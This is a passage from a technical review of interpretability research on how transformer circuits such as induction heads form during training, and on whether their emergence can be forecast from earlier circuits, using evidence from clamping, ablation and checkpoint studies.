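The network had 300 neurons and 100 inputs. It learned the terms in order, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. Abbe and colleagues call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the loss is nearly flat but still slopes downwards in a few directions, and training can stay near it for a long time before moving down one of those slopes. After the network fits a term, it reaches the next saddle and another plateau begins.

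It is uncertain how much of this carries over to other networks. The proof covers two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on particular functions of normally distributed inputs. It shows the saddle-to-saddle pattern only when each leap is larger than the one before. Experiments support the more general rule, but it remains a conjecture. The inputs to these functions are also independent of one another, unlike words in text.

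The training data can greatly affect how hard a capability is to learn. For a product of six out of $d$ inputs, the conjectured training time is about $d^5$ steps. Adding the product of the first three to the target as a separate term reduces this to about $d^2$. With 100 inputs, that is a drop from ten billion steps to ten thousand, ignoring constants. Whether a capability develops in visible stages may therefore depend on whether its components help predict other things in the data. A developer who changes the data could make a gradual gain sudden without changing the final capability.

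### No credit for a partial answer

In *The Kinetics of Training*, a single-author preprint without peer review, Dong (2026) proves that partial answers give no benefit in the case of a pure leap. Dong tests two-layer transformers on strings of 0s and 1s. At certain points, the model has to report whether the number of 1s in *K* particular positions is odd or even. Those positions lie in a short window that may also contain irrelevant positions.

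Lemma 1 concerns any predictor that ignores at least one of the *K* relevant bits. The ignored bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of everything else, and changing it reverses the answer. So whatever the predictor does use, the right answer is still equally likely to be odd or even:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A_S]=\tfrac12$$

Here *Y* is the answer, coded as 0 or 1, and $A_S$ is all the information available to the predictor, including the rest of the context. The predictor can do no better than assign a probability of one half to each answer, even if it knows four of the five bits. Dong also shows that if a model outputs one half for every input, a small change towards any function that omits a relevant bit has no first-order effect on the average loss.

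Lemma 1 is consistent with the steady progress that Barak and colleagues found, in which weights grew one by one towards the right inputs, because the lemma is about what a predictor computes, not its individual weights. A randomly initialised network usually responds slightly to all the relevant bits together. Strengthening one weight increases that joint response, so the weight can have a small gradient even though the bit it reads has no predictive value by itself. In the invented example, *a* has no gradient when *b* is exactly zero, but it has a gradient of size 0.01 when *b* is 0.01. Dong likewise says that all progress must come through the joint contribution of the *K* bits.

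On tasks the lemma covers, testing the model for partial knowledge of the answer can't give early warning. Only a measurement inside the network could reveal progress.

Dong also doubts that this progress is always steady. If the batches are much too small to reveal the Fourier gap, noise might dominate, and the circuit would form when a random fluctuation aligned enough parts. In a related task, Dong trained 60 networks per setting, with batches of 64, and compared how long they took. In the easiest setting, the times varied by only about 7 per cent. In the two hardest, they were close to an exponential distribution after an initial delay. An exponential distribution is memoryless, so after that delay, the time already spent waiting gives no information about how much longer it will take.

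This would be bad news for forecasters if it also described what happens inside each network, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Each seed gave a network different initial weights, so the spread of finishing times could come from luck during training or from initial differences that a good measurement might reveal. Repeated runs from identical weights would separate the two. When Barak and colleagues did this for sparse parity, the initial weights accounted for much of the variation. Dong also found that the networks in the hard settings had used a shortcut instead of the intended calculation, so their times don't show how waiting time depends on the number of parts.

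Dong has no equivalent proof for real language models, but investigates experimentally whether partial circuits go unrewarded in them by removing individual parts from circuits that have already formed. Dong accepts that circuits often assemble in stages when some parts are useful on their own, and applies the no-credit assumption only to the final step.

### Plateaus in transformers

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) directly tested which part of a circuit delays the rest. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head on lists of 16 numbers. The first output had to copy the first number, and each later output had to be the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The model soon learned to copy the first number, then plateaued before abruptly learning the sums.

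To solve the task, the head must attend to the two numbers that each sum requires. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on the right positions, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, this share increased notably while the loss barely fell. The model learned sooner when they multiplied the attention to those positions by ten during training, and the plateau lasted longer when they reduced it. This is evidence that attention to the right positions affects when the model learns the task. But researchers can use this measure only if they know which positions are right.

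They then trained the network with some parts fixed at their final values. When they fixed the embeddings and the attention weights that choose positions, the remaining layers learned quickly and without a significant plateau. The plateau remained when they fixed only the neuron layer, and fixing only the embeddings didn't help either.

The simple version of Nanda's argument doesn't predict this asymmetry. In the invented example, fixing either strength at 1 would let the other reach one half in about 0.7 units of time. The asymmetry may arise because the attention pattern is itself a circuit with several parts. Attending to just one of the two numbers is almost useless, since it rules out only one of the 17 possible sums. The head must find both, and the query and key weights must fit together before it can attend to either. Training may therefore plateau while the model learns what looks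 like a single component.

In theory, the parts of the induction circuit also begin growing at different rates. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces the circuit's formation to three parameters and studies them under gradient flow. Before any of them has grown, one has a gradient of order 1/*N*, while the other two have gradients of order at most 1/*N*², where *N* is a size parameter. For large *N*, the first parameter therefore grows faster at the start. The time until the whole circuit forms grows with the square of *N*. The other two gradients needn't be zero, but a researcher who tracked only those parameters would see little change at first.

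Stages can also appear when no part depends on another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) generated sequences in which the next token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. Each group contributed separately to the prediction, but some mattered more than others. By step 60, all three heads of a transformer trained on these sequences attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group.

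The order of learning depended mostly on the statistics of the data. When Yüksel and colleagues made the groups equally important, the model learned in two stages instead of three, first one group and then the other two together. With too little training data, it never completed the later stages. When every attention weight started at exactly zero, the heads remained identical and learned only one pattern, for the same reason that the invented circuit can't start from zero.

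This limits what anyone can infer from the order in which circuits appear. The second pattern in this experiment was useful all along and came second because the first had the stronger signal. Researchers who saw only the order might mistake the first pattern for a necessary precursor, although a change in the data could reverse the order.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that their stages have a saddle-to-saddle form, but only in a simplified regression version of the task. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers haven't fully established the connection between this theory and how attention heads specialise in realistic transformers.

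### Three kinds of dependence

The parts of a circuit may grow together, as in sparse parity or in induction on random tokens. None is useful alone, but each gets a weak gradient through the others from the start of training, so there is already something to measure. A researcher who knows the parts may see the capability coming long in advance. Someone who doesn't know them might notice that some weights keep moving in a consistent direction, but couldn't easily connect the movement to a particular capability.

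If each part is useful on its own, as Yüksel and colleagues' attention patterns are, each has its own gradient from the beginning that the researcher can track. Early parts may also visibly lower the loss. But the arrival of one part is little help in predicting whether another will follow, unless the researcher also knows how strongly the data favours each.

Under strict dependence, the state of the earlier circuit multiplies the gradient of the later one, as *ab* multiplies the growth of *c*. Measuring the later circuit is therefore almost useless until the earlier one is nearly complete. Measuring the earlier circuit can help predict the later one, but only if we already know what depends on it. Even then, it may be a poor predictor. For example, a previous-token head has other uses in ordinary prose, so it might form in a model that never acquires induction.

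Supplying one finished part artificially helps to tell these cases apart. If supplying any of the parts makes the others form sooner, they were probably growing together. If only one part has this effect, it was the bottleneck, as attention was in Gopalani and Hu's work. If supplying a part makes no difference to the rest, the data alone may have determined the order in which they formed. But researchers can only supply a part they already know, so the evidence about dependence in language models comes from circuits whose formation they have already observed.

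## In what order have circuits been seen to form?

One circuit forming before another is weak evidence that the later one depends on it, as Yüksel and colleagues' experiment illustrates. Some studies only compare saved checkpoints to see which circuit formed first, while others change the training and test whether the later circuit then forms at a different time.

### Orders seen in checkpoints

In the usual account of the induction circuit, which Kendiukhov repeats, previous-token heads develop before induction heads. In small models trained on artificial data, the two can be hard to separate in time. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) follows a two-layer transformer on a task where it must find an earlier match and copy what came next. At step 120, no head had a noticeable score for either role. By step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the previous token, heads in the second attended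 to the item after the match, and the loss had dropped. The paper describes this as simultaneous emergence, which would be expected if neither head is useful alone. However, one could have formed before the other by most of the 80 steps between these two snapshots.

Gaps between checkpoints cause the same problem in larger models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Xu (2026) compared up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three openly published language models that use about a billion parameters per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the correct position at least 50 times as strongly as to a baseline position. Xu also counted attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text regardless of its content.

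In OLMo, at least three induction heads were present after 23 billion tokens of training, but it took 264 billion for half of all heads to become sinks. In OLMoE, the figures were 20 billion and 419 billion, so the two developments were clearly separate in both models. In Pythia, however, the induction heads and the first large group of sinks (a tenth of all heads) both appear at the checkpoint taken after about 6 billion tokens. The previous checkpoint is at about 1 billion, so these checkpoints can't show which formed first. Olsson and colleagues' models acquired induction between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, entirely within that gap.

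Xu acknowledges that finer checkpoints might separate the transitions in Pythia. In the same preprint, Xu measured Pythia at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) to calibrate the threshold. The best induction head already had a ratio of 125, so at least one had formed well before 6 billion tokens. Counting the sinks at that checkpoint would help show whether they formed later.

The choice of milestone can reverse the apparent order. Xu recorded when each model had thirty previous-token heads, which OLMo reached at 117 billion tokens, long after induction heads appeared. But one previous-token head can be enough to supply an induction head, so the date of the thirtieth is weak evidence of which kind came first. We can't determine the order in OLMoE from public checkpoints, because the earliest already contains induction heads.

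Xu studied one training run per model and changed nothing during training. The sinks formed after the induction circuit in two of the models, but there is no evidence that they depended on it.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, found a clearer order in a circuit for two-step reasoning. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on conclusions that combine two of them. For example, if Ann's teacher is Bo and Bo's home town is Cork, the home town of Ann's teacher is Cork. By about step 14,000 the model answered over 99 per cent of its training questions correctly, but had never got more than 9.2 per cent of unseen conclusions right. It needed roughly 50 times as many steps to get nearly all of the unseen conclusions right.

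To see what changed in between, Wang and colleagues examined the model's internal state in layer 5, just after it had read the first relation ("teacher"). Throughout this period, the state strongly indicated the intermediate answer, Bo. Replacing it with the state from a different question rarely changed the final answer at first, but did so much more often as training continued. They infer that the model could already take the first step, and that the second was forming in the layers above. Before the second step formed, the model had probably memorised each conclusion without using the intermediate answer it had computed.

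The first step was useful on its own because the training data also contained the single facts. How long before the second step it formed depended heavily on the data, so its appearance could give very long warning or almost none. With 18 two-step conclusions per single fact, the model reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on unseen conclusions before it had finished fitting its training set.

For some facts, the second step did not form. Wang and colleagues showed the model 5 per cent of the facts only individually, never combined to reach a conclusion. The model learned these facts but still couldn't combine them after two million training steps. Their explanation is that the second step needs its own copy of each fact in the upper layers, and training gave the model no reason to store one there. The first step is therefore not a sure sign that the second will follow.

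### Supplying or suppressing a part during training

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) altered the attention calculation to supply previous-token information, mainly to show that induction heads cause the improvement in the use of earlier context. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small models without neuron layers, but only correlational for the claim that induction heads are responsible for most use of earlier context in large models.

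The altered calculation was in place throughout training and could have made other things easier to learn too, which weakens the experiment's evidence that induction heads depend on previous-token heads.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen et al., 2023) studied grammar in models that learn by filling in hidden words. Some attention heads came to follow grammatical relations between words before the models did well on grammar tests. Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss that suppressed or encouraged this attention pattern, and concluded that the models needed the pattern to develop grammatical ability. This intervention is fairly imprecise, because the added term changes the gradient of every weight that affects the pattern, including weights with other uses.

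Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened more directly, using a method they call clamping. They fixed chosen activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input) at the values a finished circuit would produce, while training the rest of the network.

Their two-layer transformers received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and had to output its label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the networks could succeed only by finding the matching character and copying its label. They soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent.

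Singh and colleagues then clamped different parts of the circuit from the start of training:

| Part supplied from the start | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Phase change of similar shape |
| The complete previous-token head | Much sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
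| The previous-token head and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| Everything needed to find the match, including the previous-token head | Smooth fall |

They conclude that the phase change comes mainly from three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and copying. The network learns each part fairly smoothly when the other two are already in place.

In these networks, induction would still appear suddenly even if attention to the previous token were perfect from the first step, which makes it hard to predict induction from that attention. Which part caused most of the delay also depended on the data. Singh and colleagues found that using more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more possible labels made copying much harder to learn without slowing matching. A rule based on the growth of one part could therefore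 work on one dataset and fail on another.

Singh and colleagues also found that the order in which several induction heads emerge may not reflect how hard each is to learn. They trained the network repeatedly from the same initial weights, each time with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head could eventually learn the task. Head 3 learned fastest and was also the first to emerge in the full network. Head 1 emerged second in the full network but was among the slowest when trained alone. They suggest that the presence of head 3 helped head 1 learn in the full network.

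### How many parts are missing

Dong tested whether it matters how much of a circuit already exists, using the parity task in which the answer depends on *K* positions in a short window. Dong first trained networks to produce answers in the right format, then taught them parity with one relevant position, then two, and so on, saving a copy at each stage. From each copy, Dong trained the network on a larger version of the task. These were the median waits when three parts were missing:

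| Parts in the full circuit | Parts already learned | Median wait in training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 |

The four-part circuit took 1.37 times as long as the three-part one, and the five-part circuit took 1.19 times as long. By contrast, when no parts were in place, the wait grew about 13-fold across the range of circuit sizes. Dong concludes that the wait depends on the number of missing parts, not on the circuit's size.

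The figures fit this conclusion but leave much room for others, since any wait from 1,275 to 8,050 steps is compatible with all three rows. The window also had only five positions. With three parts missing, there were ten possible sets of positions for the three-part circuit, four for the four-part circuit and one for the five-part circuit. There were fewer possibilities to search for the larger circuits, which might have hidden some effect of their size. Dong found that the small window did distort other comparisons. With a sixth position, each additional missing part multiplied the wait by 3.9 instead of 2.1.

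The copies also needed further training on the parts they had already learned, which otherwise decayed, and this training slowed some of the networks that had learned only one part. The experiment therefore doesn't supply finished parts as cleanly as clamping does, but it is still useful evidence that completed parts shorten the wait for the rest. A forecaster using this result would have to know how many parts remain, which Dong knew only from having designed the task.

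In another experiment, Dong showed that a model can become less able to form a dependent circuit even while the earlier circuit improves. Dong trained 70-million-parameter Pythia models on plain text and, at different times, added enough repeated passages to make induction useful. Models that got the repeats immediately formed induction heads after about 500 steps. Those first trained on plain text for 600 steps took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps on plain text, no induction heads formed in 4,400 further steps, although the previous-token head had kept getting stronger throughout.

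Dong attributes this to the other heads having become locked into patterns in the plain text. When Dong reset only the weights that compute queries and keys, all six models tested could form induction heads again, while none of the six left unchanged did. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a strong previous-token head does not necessarily mean induction is close.

### Removing a part afterwards

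Dong also ablated single heads in Pythia models of three sizes, testing seven capabilities at five checkpoints. The capabilities included copying, counting and making verbs agree with their subjects. If every part of a circuit contributed equally, removing one of *K* parts would leave 1 − 1/*K* of the capability, or between 50 and 83 per cent in these circuits. Dong found 32 cases that could distinguish this prediction from the capability strictly needing every part. In all 32, less of the capability remained than predicted, with a median of 17 per cent. Removing a random head from outside the circuit left the capability intact.

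However, Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the capability, and included a case only if it had at least two such heads. The selection therefore partly guarantees that removing one of them does severe damage. Dong also set a stricter test, in which no more than 25 per cent of the capability could remain, and 22 of the 32 cases passed. The significance test that Dong reports treats the 32 cases as independent, but they aren't. Three model sizes and seven capabilities make only 21 combinations, so some cases must be the same capability in the same model at different checkpoints.

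Ablation can also mislead about how a circuit formed. A complete circuit may fail without one of its parts even if that part was useful by itself earlier in training. And once a network has several copies of a part, removing one may do no harm. Singh and colleagues (2024) could remove any induction head except the strongest with almost no effect. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet accuracy was still about 98 per cent when it was the only induction head left. Dong found similar redundancy in larger Pythia models at the end of training, where copying stayed at 95 per cent whichever single head was removed. Dong therefore recommends looking for the parts shortly after a capability appears, before the copies accumulate.

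### Other routes to the same behaviour

A forecaster may also wait for the right capability while watching for the wrong circuit. In one of Dong's tasks, each answer was the sum of the previous *K* tokens, modulo 64. Dong expected the network to attend to all *K* and add them. But when two consecutive tokens both follow this rule, subtracting one sum from the other gives a shortcut:

$$s_t = 2s_{t-1} - s_{t-K-1}$$

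Here $s_t$ is the token at position *t*. The shortcut needs only two earlier tokens, however large *K* is.

Dong tested which method the networks had learned by looking at positions where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Networks adding two tokens did nearly as well there as elsewhere, so they were computing the real sum, but those adding three or four did very badly. The median learning time matched this pattern, rising from 300 steps for two tokens to 1,738 for three, then falling to 1,175 for four and about 950 for five and six. Dong estimates that extrapolating from the intended circuit would have predicted around 300,000 steps for six tokens, but the actual figure was 962.

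### Circuits that disappear

Nanda knew of no circuit that had helped early in training and later vanished. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) describe one in detail in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They again used characters and labels, but this time each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could get the label from the context or from its weights.

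The networks first learned to read a character's label from the context, using an induction circuit. Later they changed to a hybrid method: they had memorized the character's label but could give it only if it appeared somewhere in the context. To track this change, Singh and colleagues tested the networks on sequences with the two labels swapped, where a network relying on context would give the swapped label and one relying on memory would give the original. Both methods were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, after which the hybrid took over.

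The two methods shared the same second-layer heads. Singh and colleagues took the second-layer weights from the end of training and put them into earlier checkpoints. For checkpoints after the initial plateau, this made little difference to the network's behaviour. When they instead froze the first layer's weights from some checkpoint onwards, the behaviour stopped changing. The first-layer heads had switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

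Singh and colleagues also report that the induction strategy couldn't emerge quickly on its own. It relied on second-layer heads that it shared with the hybrid, and these formed as the hybrid slowly developed. The two strategies helped each other form but then competed, and the hybrid eventually displaced the induction strategy. When the image of the character in the context was identical to the one in the question, the hybrid lost its advantage and the induction strategy persisted.

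Someone who analysed only the finished network would find no previous-token heads and no sign in its behaviour that it had once read labels from context. The one clue was that the second layer depended heavily on the first, even though the hybrid strategy can work in a single layer. When Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's effect on the second layer's keys, accuracy fell from 98.7 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This dependence makes sense given that the second-layer heads had previously belonged to an induction circuit.

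In Xu's larger models, the capability persisted while the heads responsible for it changed. Of all the heads that passed the induction test either when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. In OLMoE, the ratios of the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1.

Some of these heads had stopped contributing and some had changed roles. In Pythia, removing three early induction heads lowered accuracy on an artificial induction test by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but had no effect at the end of training, by which time they had become attention sinks. One of the OLMoE heads had begun attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, which is also useful for induction. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, from only 4 or 5 per cent. Xu also found an OLMoE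 head that had always attended to the previous occurrence and never passed the induction test, although removing it lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Tracing back only the final model's induction heads would miss all of these.

### What the researchers already knew

In nearly every case, researchers found the dependent circuit first and then looked for its origins. Olsson and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, Xu and *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* all started from Elhage and colleagues' description of the induction circuit. Wang and colleagues identified the two-step circuit in a model that had already grokked, then measured the strength of the circuit's connections at earlier checkpoints.

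Dong has automated part of this process. The procedure needs only a test of the capability, but it can be run only after the capability has appeared. It ablates heads one at a time to find the circuit's parts, then checks earlier checkpoints to determine which formed first. In 10 of 11 trials, it recovered known circuits.

The clamping experiments come closest to revealing a part that nobody was looking for. Researchers had mostly studied how an induction circuit finds the match, and often assumed that copying the label was easy. When Singh and colleagues supplied the complete previous-token head, a phase change remained, so at least two of the other parts must still have been interacting. Further clamping showed that copying was one of them. The same approach might expose an unknown part of another circuit if a small model can learn the capability and researchers know enough of the circuit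 to supply its other parts. They would still have to train the model until the circuit formed.

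## Can a later capability be dated from a known earlier circuit?

Induction is the most favourable case for forecasting, because researchers already know its earlier circuit and how to measure it. Two unreviewed preprints from 2026 report successfully using previous-token heads to predict when induction will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, by Gunner Levi Howe, tests the method mainly on small transformers that Howe trained for the purpose, while Dong tests it on published language models. Both are independent researchers, and neither preprint reports a replication by anyone else.

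### Scoring a forecast

Howe argues that earlier work on warning signs never scored them as forecasts, and sets out rules for doing so. The forecaster sees only the measurements made so far and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm raised after the capability appears earns no credit, and failing to raise one beforehand counts as a miss. The forecaster chooses all thresholds on one set of runs, allowing false alarms in at most 5 per cent of the runs where the capability never appears, and then applies those thresholds to other runs.

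The event needs a fixed definition. Howe counts induction as present once the model has a "copy advantage" of at least 2 nats on repeated random text at two evaluations in a row. An earlier definition, half of the highest score the run reached, failed when one model produced an outlier late in training.

A run that stopped too early is a poor test for false alarms, because the capability might have appeared with more training. Howe therefore counts false alarms for induction on the one-layer models and the models trained without repetition, where induction can't form.

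Howe uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, to test whether the alarms put the runs in the right order. ρ is 1 if the runs' alarms come in the same order as their events, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. But an alarm that goes off during the event also gets the order right, so Howe always reports ρ with the lead time.

Howe also gave each forecast an interval and checked how many events fell inside. In the strictest tests, Howe published every number in the rule, then trained new models and scored them once.

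### Thirty runs with different seeds

The main experiment used the 30 two-layer transformers that shared one configuration. Their invented language repeated passages at varying distances, so a model couldn't succeed by copying from a fixed distance back. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

Howe's alarm went off when any first-layer head reached a previous-token score of 0.10. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events (ρ = 0.977). The median alarm came 975 steps before the event, about 15 per cent of the training needed to reach it, and all the lead times were between 825 and 1,125 steps.

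The training loss ranked the runs equally well (ρ = 0.977) when Howe chose the best loss threshold with hindsight. But the loss crossed that threshold a median of only 50 steps before the jump, and in at least one run it crossed 25 steps after, so it was detecting the phase change as it happened. Small improvements on the copying test came before the jump but did not predict its timing (ρ = −0.03).

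For these 30 runs, a forecast that ignored the model and always predicted about step 6,400 would never be wrong by more than 14 per cent. A rough forecast of Howe's target was therefore fairly easy, and the spread between the earliest and latest run only just exceeded the minimum Howe had set in advance. Using the previous-token head narrowed the forecast from a range of 1,750 steps to one of 300.

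Howe set the width of that interval by measuring, in 15 of the runs, how far each event fell from the point 975 steps after the alarm. The other 15 events all fell inside the interval. Howe then froze the rule, which predicted induction between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and applied it to two new configurations. A third blind test used a later version of the rule.

| Test | What was new | Events inside the interval |
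|---|---|---|
| Remaining seeds | Nothing but the seed | 15 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Second blind test | A different invented language | 9 of 10 |
| Third blind test (ratio rule) | A different learning rate | 5 of 5 |

The samples are small. Intervals that caught only 70 per cent of events would still catch five out of five about one time in six. Howe also reports that a suitably designed alarm never went off in 33 runs where induction couldn't form. This is good evidence that false alarms are uncommon in these settings, but the true rate could still be as high as 9 per cent.

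### When the earlier circuit has another use

In the ten runs without repetition, previous-token head scores never exceeded 0.061. The next token in that language depended only on the current one, so without repetition a previous-token head could not help predict it. Howe had expected these heads to form even in those runs, which would have caused false alarms.

Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token would be useful even without induction, by making the next token depend partly on the token before the current one. Two earlier attempts had failed because one language was impossible to learn and the other had so much else to learn that induction didn't appear in the available time. In ten of the runs, induction still couldn't form, but the previous-token score crossed the threshold between steps 650 and 4,400, so the original rule gave a false alarm in all ten.

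Ordinary text is more like this second language. Dong's Pythia models that trained on plain text for too long had previous-token heads that were strong and still strengthening, but they didn't acquire induction when repeated passages were added. Someone using Howe's original rule would have expected induction in those models too.

Howe's solution was a combined rule, specified in advance, that raised an alarm only when, at the same evaluation, the previous-token score was high and the model had begun to improve on the copying test. The rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where induction appeared, it ranked the runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

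It isn't clear whether the circuit still determined when the alarm came. If the combined alarm came at the usual point in these runs, about 84 per cent of the way to the event, it came near step 10,000. The previous-token heads had probably formed thousands of steps earlier, as they had in the blocked runs. The alarm's timing would then depend on the early improvement in copying, which gave no timing information in the first language. A forecaster would need to know which kind of language they had to decide which signal to trust.

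### From a fixed delay to a ratio

Predicting induction 975 steps after each alarm worked in the first two blind tests because the changes made in those tests hardly affected the speed of training. When Howe halved the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, the gap between the alarm and induction grew 2.27-fold. Halving the batch size, the number of examples per step, increased the gap 2.35-fold.

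The ratio between the two times was much more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 0.843 of the time to induction, and always between 0.739 and 0.898. This gives the rule

$$t_{\mathrm{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\mathrm{alarm}}$$

Howe noticed this only after seeing the data, so the third blind test was needed to check it. The prediction, fixed in advance, was that induction would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. The five observed ratios were between 1.160 and 1.226.

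The ratio rule applies more widely than the fixed delay but is less precise. An alarm at step 5,500 gives a predicted range of about 6,100 to 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the spread of the 30 original runs. The fixed delay is more useful if a developer has already trained several models with the same settings, while the ratio helps when a change in settings has made the old dates unreliable.

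Howe can't explain why the ratio should be near 0.84, but suggests that induction may compete with other learnable patterns for the gradient. Without an explanation, there is little reason to expect the same ratio for another capability or a much larger model.

### Predicting the date before training

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, don't need to look inside the model at all. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 to 350 million parameters on web text, varying the batch size and the context length (the number of tokens the model sees at once), and recorded when the induction score started to rise. They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted an equation to all 35:

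$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here *U* is the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form, *B* is the number of sequences per batch and *C* is the context length. Doubling the batch size reduces *U* by about 23 per cent, but the model has trained on 55 per cent more tokens by that point. The number of parameters made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the equation's accuracy, because the number of tokens is steps times batch size times context length, so both numbers include the known factor *BC*. A better test is to fit the equation to four fifths of the models and predict the number of steps for the rest. In most of these tests, the equation explained 80 to 90 per cent of the variation, which is still very good for a forecast made before training starts.

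Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form. They generated text with natural word-pair statistics, then controlled how often a token A recurred after an earlier pair A B, and how often B followed A again. When 10 per cent of tokens were such recurrences, induction heads formed unless B followed only 10 or 20 per cent of the time. When B followed 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, however common the recurrences were. In another experiment with fully synthetic data, repetition alone didn't produce induction heads if each token was otherwise independent of the one before.

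A developer could use these results to predict induction without waiting for a previous-token head to form. The equation gives the same date for every seed, but Aoyama and colleagues found that three seeds gave similar dates in each of six configurations. The equation may also need refitting for other kinds of data. Halving the batch size delays induction by 29 per cent according to the equation, but the delay in Howe's small models must have been more than twofold if the ratio stayed near its usual value.

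### Dong's rule and a constant forecast

All six Pythia models used batches of 1,024 sequences and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the equation gives the same date for each. Howe's measurements of five Pythia models, with 70, 160 or 410 million parameters, are broadly consistent with this. In all five, induction appeared at the checkpoint after about 2.1 billion tokens. At the previous checkpoint, after 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score was 0.37 and the induction score was 0.019.

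Howe found the same order in two generations of OLMo. After 8 billion tokens, the first-generation model had a previous-token score of 0.43 but a copy advantage of only 0.71 nats, which passed the 2-nat threshold by 12 billion. The second-generation model had a previous-token head but no sign of induction at 1 billion tokens. Induction was present at 21 billion, the next checkpoint Howe used. The checkpoints are too far apart to test the ratio in these models.

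Dong nevertheless reports precise timing from public checkpoints, dating each circuit by the training step at which its best head reaches a score of 0.5 and interpolating between checkpoints. In five Pythia models, induction came at 1.241 times the date of the previous-token head. Dong then used the same ratio to predict when induction would appear in six more models. All six dates fell within the 25 per cent margin set in advance, with a median error of 5.0 per cent.

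The number comes from a theory in which each additional part multiplies the expected wait by the same factor. The previous-token head is one part and the whole circuit has *K*, so the ratio of their expected dates is

$$e^{\beta(K-1)}$$

For induction, *K* is 2 and the ratio is $e^{\beta}$. Since Dong fitted β to the observed ratio, the induction results alone can't show that the formula depends on *K* correctly. Dong also found a ratio of 2.1 for a four-part circuit, which fits a similar β, but describes this as a check made after the fact.

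The theory also assumes that circuits form by a nearly memoryless process. If the wait after the alarm in Howe's experiment were memoryless, with a mean of 975 steps, about 12 of the 30 waits would have been shorter than 500 steps, but none was shorter than 825. Accurate dating was possible in those runs because the length of the second stage varied so little. Dong finds that successive stages in one run tend to be fast or slow together, which would make their ratio steadier, but that pattern doesn't follow from memoryless waiting.

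Dong also made the same kind of prediction from 200 randomly chosen heads. The error was 42.5 per cent for the random heads and 8.7 per cent for the previous-token head, so the previous-token head is a much better predictor than an arbitrary head. But a single date for all the models is a harder baseline to beat.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists Pythia's early checkpoints as steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then step 1,000 and every thousand steps thereafter. Induction therefore formed between steps 512 and 1,000 in Howe's five models. Always predicting step 677 would give an error of at most 32 per cent in these models, which is already better than the random heads. This prediction would meet Dong's 25 per cent margin for any true date between steps 542 and 902.

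Guessing the same step every time would probably do much better than that, because interpolation pulls the estimated dates together. With Howe's induction scores of 0.019 at step 512 and 0.93 at step 1,000, Dong's method gives a crossing near step 729. If another model had the same score at step 512 but only 0.7 at step 1,000, the estimate would be about 821, and with a perfect score of 1.0 it would be about 711. Always guessing 760 would be within 8 per cent of all three estimates. Dong's own median error ranged from 4.4 to 13.0 per cent across reasonable choices of threshold and interpolation method.

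So a constant could plausibly do as well as Dong's rule on these models. We would need the estimated date for each model to be sure, and Dong says the data files are public. The held-out models were also similar to the ones used to fit the rule. Five of the six were versions trained on data with duplicates removed, and the sixth was Pythia 1B.

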